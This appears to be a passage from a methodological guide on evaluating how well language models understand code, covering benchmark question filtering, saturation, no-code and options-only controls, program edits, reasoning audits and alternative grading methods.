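The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives LongBench v2 scores for SK Telecom's model A.X K2 and three others. After testing the models, the South Korean company dropped 87 of the 503 questions because they contained Chinese characters, sometimes only in code comments, although the benchmark is supposed to be in English. This removed 20 of the 50 code questions. The scores with and without the dropped questions come from the same answers, because the company didn't run the models again.

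| Model | All 50 code questions | Remaining 30 | Removed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 64% | 60% | 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64% | 53% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| A.X K2 | 54% | 40% | 75% |

The last column follows from the other two. A.X K2 answered 27 questions correctly, but the company removed 15 of those, so its score fell from 54% to 40%. It had been level with Nemotron 3 Ultra and was now 13 points behind, a gap of four of the remaining 30 questions. A.X K2's intervals are also wide, at 40% to 67% before the change and 25% to 58% after it.

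The removed questions seem to have been easier, especially for A.X K2, but 20 questions are too few to tell why. The code scores weren't the reason for the change. A.X K2's overall score rose from 62.2% to 63.9%, moving it from third place to second. SK Telecom published both sets of results and advises readers to treat the category scores as broad indicators. An evaluator should decide which questions to exclude before seeing any scores, because even a defensible rule can favour one model if it is chosen afterwards.

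### Saturation

A quiz is saturated when every model scores close to the maximum. It can no longer show which model is better, because the scores differ by only a few questions. On Ku's 77-question test, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each got one question wrong, and Kimi K2 Thinking got none wrong. A one-question difference is no reason to believe that Kimi is the best of the four.

The public COBOL quiz in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* also barely distinguished between models when it used the shortest program excerpts. Four models scored between 95.1% and 98.4%. These percentages are consistent with a quiz of 61 questions, which would mean the best and worst models differed by two answers. Without answer options, the same models scored between 49% and 67%, so their abilities did differ.

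Saturation can also hide the effect of an experiment, as it might if current models took the L8WAIT quiz. *Bits or permutations?* describes a test by Tamba in which four models answered questions with the options in every possible order. Tamba could detect a preference for certain positions only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above 95%, the models made too few mistakes for a preference to show.

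Distinguishing a model with 98% accuracy from one with 99% using McNemar's test would take at least 600 questions, even if the stronger model was right on every question where their results differed. Writing harder questions is usually a better use of the experts' time than adding more of the same difficulty, provided the difficulty comes from following the code rather than from unclear wording. The old quiz can still be used to check that a new model hasn't become worse.

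## Testing whether the answers depend on the code

A model can do well on a code quiz without using the code provided, for example by relying on a memorized copy of the program, general knowledge of the programming language or clues in the options. An evaluator can find out how much of a score depends on the code by withholding part of the material and measuring how far the score falls.

### What to withhold

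These are the usual conditions, from the most information to the least:

| Condition | What the model receives | What can still lead to right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments or documentation | Instructions, question and options | Reading the instructions, and everything listed below |
| No code | Question and options | Memory of the program, general knowledge, clues in the question, and everything listed below |
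| Options only | Options | Clues in the options, a preferred letter, or a good guess at what the question was |

If a model answers correctly in the no-code condition, the answer can't have come from code in the prompt, although the model may have seen the same code in training. In the options-only condition, a correct answer can't have come from the question either. Removing comments and documentation stops the model from copying an answer out of them, but it leaves the names in the program, which are often English words that describe what the code is for.

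The evaluator then compares the conditions. If a model scores 80% with the program and 30% without it on four-option questions, it needed the program for most of its right answers. If it scores 80% either way, it may still read code very well, but the quiz can't show that.

The no-code prompt should tell the model that something is missing and ask for its best guess. Otherwise the model may reply that it can't answer without the code. If the evaluator counts such replies as wrong, the no-code score will be too low and the code will seem more useful than it is. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave each unusable reply a score of 0.25, the chance level with four options.

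### The 75% on L8WAIT

The four models in the MITRE study averaged 75% on the advanced L8WAIT quiz with no code and 84% with the uncommented program. Without the code they were 25 points short of a perfect score, and the code made up 9 of those points:

(84 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 36%

When also given the comments, they scored 90%, which makes up 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. Correcting for guessing would not change these shares.

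Sabetto and colleagues infer from the 75% that L8WAIT was probably in the models' training data. Later in the paper they drop the "probably" and describe the models as having seen the code. They may be right, since Walmart published the program on GitHub. The quiz itself was new, so the models could have memorised only the program and not the answers. But a program can be in the training data without a model remembering it in enough detail to answer questions about it, and the 75% has other possible explanations:

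- **General knowledge of assembler.** Some of the advanced questions are about the meaning of commands. A model that knows what a mainframe instruction does can answer such a question without seeing where L8WAIT uses it.
- **Clues in the questions.** A question has to describe part of the program in order to ask about it, and even the name L8WAIT suggests waiting. If the models saw all 37 questions together, one question could also give away the answer to another.
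- **Clues in the options.** The right answer may be longer or more precise than the others. The team also did not randomise its position, so a model with a favourite letter could have gained or lost marks.

An options-only run on the same quiz and a no-code run on a different quiz would help to separate these explanations. The second quiz would cover a new, unpublished assembler program, with the same kinds of questions by the same experts. The table shows the expected results if one explanation accounted for most of the 75%, assuming four options per question.

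| Main source of the 75% | Options only | No code, unpublished program |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of L8WAIT | Falls towards 25% | Falls |
| General knowledge of assembler | Falls towards 25% | Stays high |
| Clues in the questions | Falls towards 25% | Stays high |
| Clues in the options | Stays high | Stays high |

If the models scored 70% when shown only the answer options, memory would explain little of their performance. A score of 30% would mean that they needed the questions, but it would not show whether they relied on memory or general knowledge, because a model needs the question to use either. Testing them on the unpublished program separates the two, because no model can remember it.

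The experts could also mark which of the 37 questions are about assembler in general and which are about this program. If the models scored 95% on the general questions and 50% on the rest, most of the 75% would come from knowing the language. The marking would take the experts an hour or two and require no new runs.

The team's existing data could also show whether false comments are worse than having no program at all. The ten questions used to test the basketball comments came from the advanced quiz, which the models had already answered without code. The models scored 73% on these ten with accurate comments and 61% with the false ones. If they scored about 70% with no code, the false comments left them worse off than having no program. If they scored about 40%, they were still getting useful information from the program's instructions despite the comments. The published results do not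 give a separate no-code score for these ten questions. The team never ran the basic quiz without code, so it is hard to say how much of the 96% on that quiz depended on the program.

### Filtering out questions that don't need the code

Evaluators can also run the no-code test while building the quiz and drop the questions that a model answers correctly. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) did this for LongCodeQA, a set of 443 four-option questions about 98 Python projects. The model receives each question with the whole project, which can run to a million tokens.

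The questions come from closed issues on GitHub. GPT-4 discarded issues about topics such as bug fixes, new features and installation, then turned the discussions in the others into multiple-choice questions. Rando and colleagues noticed that general coding knowledge was enough to answer 64% of these questions, so they had GPT-4 answer every question without access to the project and removed those it got right. After all the filtering, only 3.99% of the original issues had become usable questions.

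The 64% figure is a reason to be careful when generating code questions automatically. These questions came from real discussions among people working on a particular project, and most could still be answered without the project's code. Any programmer can guess the answer to "Why does this function close the file when it finishes?", even though the question may be about one specific file.

The filter seems to have worked fairly well. Rando and colleagues checked 54 of the remaining questions by hand, nine from each of six ranges of project size, and judged that 52 required detailed research in the project. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be from 87% to 99%.

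If GPT-4 answered each question only once, though, this kind of filtering also threw out many good questions because of lucky guesses. It would be better to ask each question several times with the options in different orders, and drop it only if the model is consistently right.

The filter also depends on what GPT-4 could answer without the code. A newer model may have been trained on more information about the same projects, possibly including the GitHub discussions that supplied the right answers. Each new model therefore needs its own no-code run, even on a quiz that has already been filtered this way. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* raises another concern about this benchmark, that a model might match words in the question to words in the options. The filter should have removed many of the questions that can be answered this way, because GPT-4 could have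 matched the words too.

*SWE-QA-Pro* uses 26 little-known Python projects because models already know a lot about popular ones. Its developers had three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer draft questions without access to the code. The questions are not multiple-choice, so another model scored the replies against reference answers. The developers dropped the questions on which the three models did well, and 260 remained after further checks by people.

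They then tested a larger group of models with and without access to the projects. The judge scored each of five qualities out of 10, for a maximum of 50.

| Model | Used in the filter | Without the project | With the project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 25.5 | 39.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 27.7 | 40.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 26.6 | 33.1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 27.6 | 38.7 | 11.1 |
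| GPT-4.1 | No | 28.7 | 38.5 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 24.3 | 23.7 | −0.6 |

The filtering explains some of the gain for the first three models, because the developers kept questions that these models had answered badly without the code. But DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 were not used in the filtering and still gained 10 or 11 points, so the questions do seem to require the code.

Models earned more than half the points without seeing the project because two of the five qualities scored were relevance and clarity, and a clear, relevant answer can be completely wrong. Without the project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.7 for relevance and 8.1 for clarity but only 3.3 for correctness. With the project, its correctness score rose to 7.3. The correctness score is therefore a better measure than the total of how much the model depended on the code.

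Llama's result shows that a small gain from seeing the code can be due to the model rather than the questions. Access to the project helped the other models but not Llama, which the developers attribute to its weak use of the tools for searching and reading files. An evaluator who had tested only Llama might have wrongly concluded that the questions didn't depend on the code. It therefore makes sense to run the no-code control on several models, including at least one known to read code well.

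### Separating the code from its documentation

*Code-QA-Bench* (May 2026) uses popular projects and measures how much models already know about them. Its developers at the Chinese company Baidu chose ten Python projects and ran every question in three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question. In the code-only condition, it can also explore a copy of the project with all comments, built-in descriptions of functions, and documentation files automatically removed. In the documented condition, it can explore the complete project.

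The models answer in their own words, and GPT-5.4 scores each answer out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Dividing the total by 15 gives a score between 0 and 1. The main set has 528 questions whose reference answers a reader should be able to work out from the code alone. A second set has 100 questions whose answers depend on the documentation.

| Questions and model | Closed-book | Code only | Documented |
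|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| Main set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Main set, Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Main set, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Main set, mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| Documentation set, mean | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The paper's summary reports a mean gain of 0.23 from access to the code, but this figure covers only the 100 documentation questions, where the score rose from 0.629 to 0.860. The gain on the 528 main questions was larger, at 0.357. Access to the code closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on the main set and 62% on the documentation set. These shares are much higher than the 36% for L8WAIT, but the comparison is rough because only free answers can earn partial credit.

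Closed-book scores reward memory and rank the models differently from scores with the code, so they are a poor guide to how well a model reads code. Without the project, Claude scored 0.118 higher than DeepSeek on the main set, but with the code they were nearly equal. Gemini was slightly ahead of DeepSeek without the project and 0.12 behind with the code.

Documentation made almost no difference on the main set, partly because the developers had a model remove or rewrite any claim in the reference answers that a reader could not confirm from the code. The other 100 questions are more informative because their answers came from the documentation. Models with only the code still scored 0.860 on these, and adding the documentation raised the score by only 0.071, so the models could apparently infer much of what the documentation says.

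The code-only copies kept all the original names, which made it easier for the models to infer what the code does. The developers give the example of `validate_email_format`, a function whose purpose is obvious from its name. They suggest replacing such names with meaningless ones to measure how much the names help, but have not done so. The uncommented version of L8WAIT has the same problem, although names in old assembler programs tend to be short and cryptic.

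The exact scores warrant some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers, which may have raised its own scores, and nobody has compared GPT-5.4's marks with those of human experts. These problems should have less effect on the differences between conditions, because GPT-5.4 marked answers to the same questions in each condition.

Models may also be able to answer some SWE-QA questions without seeing the code, because its twelve Python projects include all ten in *Code-QA-Bench*, where current models earn half the points closed-book. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that models may have seen the projects in training, but they do not report how models score without the code.

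Elkoussy and Perez tested the effect of adding irrelevant passages of code to the relevant ones. Accuracy barely changed. Llama-3.3-70B went from 74.4% to 74.3%, and two smaller models each lost a little over one point. Elkoussy and Perez treat this as robustness to noise, and it may be, but a model that hardly used the code would also be unaffected by extra code. Giving the models the questions without any code would show which explanation is right, and would take less compute than the test with added passages because the prompts would be much shorter.

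### Answering from the options alone

Most of the evidence on options-only answers comes from general-knowledge quizzes. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave four models the options from three popular benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points. The models, which include Llama 2 and Falcon, are now of only historical interest, but the methods the researchers used to try to explain the result are still useful.

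The researchers tested for memorisation by giving the models each question with four blank options, or with the right answer in all four places. A model could reliably pick the right letter only if it remembered the letter from training. Scores stayed close to the baseline, so this kind of memory was not the main cause of the models' success. The researchers then had models judge each option on its own. Judging options separately explained some of the success, but models often did better when they could compare all the options.

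Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. A sample of Llama 2's answers included 43 cases in which it had guessed an answerable question and chosen the right option. In 42% of those cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

Prompting a model may not reveal every clue. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched more thoroughly in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another, so it could not rely on memorised answers. The last column of the table applies the usual correction for guessing.

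| Benchmark | Options | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23%, rather than 41%, when the researchers prompted it without any training. An options-only run with an ordinary prompt can therefore miss many of the clues in a quiz.

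The six extra options in MMLU-Pro probably prevent guessing less than intended, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them. When the right answer and the distractors come from different writers, they are likely to differ in length, phrasing or level of detail. A trained model can learn these differences without knowing anything about the subject. If it could recognise all six added options, it would be choosing among the original four, and its chance level would return to 25%.

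Having one language model write the questions and all the options doesn't necessarily help. Chandak and colleagues also tested a version of MMLU that a model had written this way from documents, and their trained model reached 61% on it. One possible reason is that the right answer is more specific, because it is based on the source while the other options have to be invented.

Some code quizzes have the same weakness. CodeMMLU's completion task, for example, mixes published HumanEval solutions with model-written distractors, so a model could pick the option it has seen before or the one that looks human-written. Running the distractors against tests can't reveal this problem.

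The right answers in SWE-QA match the distractors in style, but without an options-only run, we can't know whether this precaution worked. Attempts to remove clues from the options can fail. Without the questions, prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the older benchmark HellaSwag, but the model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

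Training a model in this way takes hundreds of questions or more, so it would not work for a quiz like the one on L8WAIT, where half of the 37 questions would provide only 18 examples. For a small quiz, the practical choice is to give the options to several strong models and, if possible, to a few people.

*(Im)Paired Programming* includes a human check of this kind. Some of its questions asked participants to recall code they had just submitted, for example by choosing between their own code and an equivalent piece written by GPT-5.2. The researchers worried that the AI-written option might be recognisable by its style, so they had two students answer 12 questions without seeing the code they were about. The students got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

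This is reassuring, but two people answering 12 questions each give only 24 answers, too few to detect a weak clue. People may also miss patterns that a model can pick up. The students' result shows that the right answers were not obvious, but the options could still contain clues.

### Whether models take the shortcut

A well-written quiz can still produce a high options-only score. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the options-only test with 12 newer models and read some of the reasoning the models wrote before answering. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Letting a model reason more helped only slightly.

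Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a right answer, the model no longer chose correctly. More often, models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. On the science questions, a model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it went on to choose the right answer, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. The models' written reasoning passed several checks for consistency with their answers, though it is not a perfect record of how they reached them.

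Balepur and colleagues built this distinction into BenchMarker, their tool for checking quizzes. It flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly. On this view, a model that reconstructs a question and then answers it has shown the knowledge the quiz was supposed to test. Requiring an incorrect guess reduced the share of flagged questions in TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%.

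That defence doesn't carry over to code quizzes. A question about a program should be impossible to answer without the program, even for someone who knows exactly what the question is. If a model can work out from the options that a question is about why a routine waits, and then choose the right reason, it has shown general knowledge and good inference, but not that it can read the routine. Any right answer in the options-only condition is therefore a problem for a code quiz, unless it was a lucky guess.

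A better objection to reading too much into these controls is that a model may not use a shortcut when it has the full question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with pairs of common-sense questions that share the same two options but have different right answers. For example, "the sun" might be right for one question and "the rain" for the other. Any method that looks only at the options will choose the same answer both times and get exactly half of the questions right.

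They found 820 such questions by searching existing benchmarks for cases in which the right answer to one question was a distractor in another, and vice versa. Models that owed their high scores mainly to clues in the options should have dropped in the ranking on the new set, but the rankings of 12 models on the old and new questions agreed closely, with Kendall's τ at about 0.9. Chandak and colleagues accept the point and say that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a shortcut when it can see the question. However, the rankings would also have stayed the same if all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree, so the test can't rule out some use of shortcuts.

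The objection applies equally to the no-code condition. The models in the MITRE study could answer 75% of the questions without L8WAIT, but they may still have read the program carefully when they had it, and may well have used it for questions they could also have answered without it. The 9-point gain is therefore the net improvement in score from having the code, not the share of answers that came from reading it. The scores from these controls show what a quiz can prove, but are less useful for estimating what a model did.

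Quiz writers can make shortcuts useless by giving several questions the same options, as in the four `wait_time` questions with the options 2, 4, 5 and 10. For questions about purpose, the expert can choose four routines from one program, write a one-line description of each, and use all four descriptions as the options for each question. A model that sees only the options can do no better than 25% on average. If the questions refer to the routines by line number instead of by name, a model that sees the questions but not the code will do no better than that either, unless it remembers the program line by line.

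## Comparing quiz scores with other tests of code understanding

A high quiz score is better evidence of understanding if the model also does well on other tests of the same knowledge. The evaluator can edit the program and repeat the question, remove the answer options, or have the model check or write code. These tests have their own weaknesses, so a result that disagrees with the quiz doesn't prove the quiz was wrong.

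### Editing the program and asking again

The `wait_time` function returns 4 for priority 4 and queue 12 because it shortens the wait to 2 and then doubles it. The evaluator can check whether a model got this answer from the code by making a small edit to the code and asking again.

| Edit | Right answer for priority 4 and queue 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Raise the first threshold from 3 to 4 | 10 |
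| Replace all the names with meaningless ones | 4 |
| Add a variable that the function never uses | 4 |
| Raise the second threshold from 10 to 11 | 4 |

After the first threshold goes up, a priority of 4 no longer shortens the wait, so the wait stays at 5 and then doubles to 10. The options 2, 4, 5 and 10 still work, and running the edited function confirms the new correct answer.

A model that still chooses 4 has given the answer for the old program. It may have memorized that program in training, or treated the condition as "urgent jobs wait less" without checking the number. Choosing 5 would suggest a different mistake, because a model could get 5 by applying the new threshold but not doubling the wait.

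If the model switches from 4 to another answer when only the names change, it was probably relying on the names. This doesn't prove that it can't follow the code, since good names help human programmers too. The switch could also be random variation, so the evaluator should repeat the question on the unedited program to see how often the answer changes anyway.

The evaluator needs both edits that change the correct answer and edits that leave it the same. A model that ignores the code and always answers 4 passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, and fails only when an edit changes the answer. Giving credit only when the model is right both before and after an answer-changing edit also reduces the effect of luck, since a random guesser with four options gets both right about 6% of the time.

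Renaming is a fair test for questions about what a function returns, which names can't affect, but not always for questions about what it is for, because the names may be the only evidence of that. Without its names, nothing in `wait_time` indicates that it involves jobs or waiting, so a model that describes it as "a function that takes two numbers and returns 2, 4, 5 or 10" has read it correctly.

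Experiments have found that removing names affects both kinds of question. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that models that had summarised a program's purpose described it line by line once the names were gone. That is partly reasonable, for the reason above. But models also became less accurate at predicting a program's output on both sets of programs tested, although the researchers had expected accuracy to stay about the same. This is stronger evidence that the models relied on names where they should have followed the program's instructions.

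### Experiments with harmless edits

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested nine models on predicting the output of Python programs. They made five kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, then ran each edited program to confirm this. Most of the models could try again after a wrong answer, up to about five times.

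One of their examples is a function that collects numbers until it has as many as the user asked for. The collection starts with the number 1 in it, so if the user asks for one number, the loop never runs and the user gets 1. SemCoder, a small model trained to reason about code, answered this correctly, but got it wrong when the researchers renamed the collection from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`.

The table shows how often three of the models predicted the right output for 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems.

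| Edit | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 100.0% | 62.6% |
| Rename something | 98.5% | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Reverse a comparison, such as `a < b` to `b > a` | 81.0% | 76.0% | 58.5% |
| Swap the two branches of a condition | 78.3% | 71.4% | 50.7% |
| Rewrite one type of loop as another | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.1% |
| Move the last rounds of a loop outside it | 29.0% | 29.6% | 18.4% |

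Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on how a program is written. However, the scores in the last row may be low because the edit could not be applied to most of the programs. All nine models scored between 24% and 33% of their original accuracy after this edit, although they differ greatly in ability. This is the pattern one would expect if only about 30% of the programs contained a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures, in which case GPT-5.2's 29% would be almost perfect. This is only an inference, because the paper does not report how many programs each edit applied to, but the large drops are hard to interpret without those numbers.

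Renaming is less open to this objection, because nearly every program has something to rename. Eight of the nine models did slightly or much better after renaming, possibly because the researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program, which gave a model more chances to be right. Gemini-3's score fell by 32 points, which neither explanation accounts for.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in each of 1,307 Python and Java programs, for example by making a loop stop one step early, and asked ten models which line was wrong. If a model found the fault, they edited the program in ways that didn't change its behaviour and asked the same model again in a new conversation. Across 750,013 tasks, models missed 78% of the faults they had found before.

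Some of those failures were probably due to chance rather than the edits. If a model has a 50% chance of finding a certain fault, then even after succeeding once, it will fail half the time when asked again about the same program. On the Python programs, models originally found between 9% and 59% of the faults, depending on the model and the type of fault, so many of their successes may have been partly luck. Haroon and colleagues do not report repeating the question on unedited programs, which would have shown how much of the 78% was due to chance.

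Their results for different numbers of edits are more convincing. Models found the fault again in 42.9% of the Python cases after one harmless edit of a given kind, and in 29.3% after eight. Chance variation would affect both figures equally, so the additional edits must have made the task harder. Of the edits used in both languages, adding code that never runs lowered accuracy the most, to an average of 20%, compared with 26% for misleading comments and 29% for misleading variable names.

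Such a test can go wrong if the code contains a second, unplanned fault, as may have happened in one of their examples. The program places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the planted fault, but after the researchers added a misleading comment and two misleading names, it chose a line that adds a result to the list of solutions. As printed in the paper, that line adds an empty list, which looks like a fault too. If it is, both of the model's answers were defensible.

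The position of the fault also mattered. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last quarter. A quiz with most of its questions about the beginning of a file could therefore overestimate how well a model understands the rest.

The false comments that Lam and colleagues added to programs were one part of their CodeCrash test. *TREAT* (2025), a wider set of tests that reuses CodeCrash, describes two other parts. One combines renaming, reformatting and adding useless code, and the other gives the model a plausible but wrong hint about the output. When given these hints, the reasoning model QwQ-32B produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens on some questions. An edit can therefore affect a model in ways that accuracy alone doesn't show.

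### Right answers with wrong reasons

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had three experts label the explanations that came with right answers on LiveCodeBench. The experts labelled each explanation without knowing which model had written it, then resolved their disagreements. An explanation counted as sound only if it correctly described how the program gets from the input to the output.

| Model | Right predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
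|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

For GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, 0.2% is one answer each. Flawed reasoning was very common among right answers from small, older models and almost absent from those of the two strongest. But the strong models may have had an advantage, because LiveCodeBench came out in 2024, before their release, and could have been in their training data.

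In one of the flawed cases, a function checks whether a piece of text consists of the first letters of a list of words. The words are "an" and "apple" and the text is "a", so the function returns false because the first letters are "aa". A quiz would mark Mistral's answer of "false" as correct, even though Mistral's reason was that "apple" doesn't start with "a".

The experts may have been too generous to some models. Another model, GraniteCode, first answered "true" to the same question. When told this was wrong, it switched to "false" and explained that the first letters of the two words are "an". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as an example of sound reasoning, but the first letters are "aa". The question had only two possible answers, so the model could find the right one on its second try without any understanding. The true share of flawed reasoning could therefore be higher than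 the table shows, at least for models that often needed several attempts.

### Taking away the options

In free-answer grading, the model answers the question in its own words, without seeing the options. A second model then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. They argue that it is more reliable than asking a model to judge a reply without a reference, because comparing two answers is usually easier than working out whether one is right.

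They tested this on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A program can check free-form answers to these problems exactly, though they are not code questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered the problems both freely and as multiple-choice questions. The researchers then used Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, to measure how well each marking method agreed with the exact check on individual problems.

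| Marking method | Agreement with the exact check (π) |
|---|---|
| Free answers, compared with the reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Free answers, compared with the reference by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Free answers, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

An invented example with similar proportions shows what 0.26 means. Suppose a model faces 100 problems and can solve 52 of them without options.

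| | Solves it without options | Can't solve it without options |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the quiz | 47 | 29 |
| Wrong in the quiz | 5 | 19 |

The quiz score is 76%, and the two tests agree on 66 problems. To find the agreement expected by chance, take the average share of right answers in the two tests, which is 64%. Two tests with that average would agree by chance on about 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of the problems, so

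π = (0.66 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.26

In 29 of the 34 disagreements, the model answered the quiz question correctly but couldn't solve the problem without the options. That is 85%, the same share that Chandak and colleagues found in the real data. With four options, random guessing would account for only about 12 of the 29. The model could have got the others by ruling out options or working backwards from them.

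The size of this effect on MATH is weak evidence of its size on code. The COBOL quiz described earlier is more relevant, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far lower on the same kind of question without answer options.

Deleting the options from a multiple-choice question doesn't always leave a usable open-ended question. Asked what `t = t * 2` does in `wait_time`, a model might reply that it multiplies t by two. This is true, but it's unclear whether it matches the key, "It doubles the waiting time." The options would have shown what kind of answer the question called for. When Chandak and colleagues converted two general science and knowledge quizzes, they removed more than half of the questions for reasons like this. Questions about a function's output convert more easily because a script can compare the numbers without a second model.

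Models can also answer open-ended questions from memory. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,318 questions about Java projects from Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of them. The models reached about 58% accuracy without seeing the projects and about 64% with the best code-retrieval tool. High-scoring replies often repeated Stack Overflow answers word for word, and the models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. Testing the models without the code is therefore as necessary for open-ended questions as for multiple-choice quizzes.

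### Marking explanations with a checklist

A question about how a large project works may need an answer with several parts. Simple matching against a reference can't grade such answers well, so *RepoProbe* uses checklists. Its 500 questions come from GitHub discussions with an accepted answer. A typical project has about 1,200 files, which the model can search and read before answering.

Each checklist has one to four facts worth nine points in total, plus one point for clarity. For a hypothetical question about `wait_time`, such as why an urgent job sometimes waits 4 instead of 2, the checklist could give five points for saying that a queue above 10 doubles the wait, and four for saying that the doubling happens after the priority has shortened the wait. The marking model must give its reasons before choosing a score, and it can choose only scores that the checklist allows.

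Of 20 models, GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, at 62.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of perfect answers, at 27.5%. GPT-5.2 earned 84.7% of the points for clarity but 60.3% of those for facts, and all the other models also scored higher on clarity than on facts. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but this gap may persist. A reader who judges an explanation by how well it reads will tend to overrate the model's understanding.

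Marking models also make this mistake. The researchers compared the checklists with a common alternative, in which a model rates an answer on five general qualities. For GPT-5.2, the general ratings were 91.3% and the checklist scores were 76.3%. The general ratings also varied more when the researchers repeated the marking five times. One answer received 50% in one run and 90% in another because the marking model treated an extra claim first as a contradiction and then as a useful addition.

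More consistent marks aren't necessarily more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and did the marking, so an error in interpreting a reference answer could recur in every run. People checked the questions and checklists before the test, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Open questions can also reveal behaviour that a multiple-choice quiz would miss. Asked an open question about a project, some models proposed rewriting its code when changing a setting would have been enough. In a quiz, a model can get the mark by knowing what a setting does, even if it would not have thought to use it.

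### Checking outputs and writing code

Mächtle and colleagues gave models a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was correct. They produced the wrong outputs by running the same program on a different input. For `wait_time`, this method might pair priority 4 and queue 12 with the output 10, which is correct for priority 2 and queue 12. A model therefore can't reject a wrong output just because it looks unlike the program's usual results.

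The test had 12,563 cases, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, scored 96.0%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.8% and CodeLlama 13B scored 50.6%. UniXcoder, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on this task, scored 81.5%.

Accuracy alone doesn't show a model's strong preference for one answer. Assuming that half of the outputs were right, the paper's more detailed figures for the prompted models match their accuracies only if two of the columns were swapped. With those columns switched back, Llama accepted 51% of the right outputs and about 4% of the wrong ones, while CodeLlama rejected nearly everything. A model's preference for one answer can therefore distort a yes-or-no test, just as a preference for the letter B can distort a multiple-choice quiz.

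The researchers then tried to predict which cases a model would get right. They began with about 300 measures of each case, such as the program's length and number of branches. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from all the measures averaged 0.55, and predictions from only the 17 or so most useful averaged 0.63. A small model that read the program, input and output directly achieved 0.86. Mächtle and colleagues infer that different things make code hard for models and for people.

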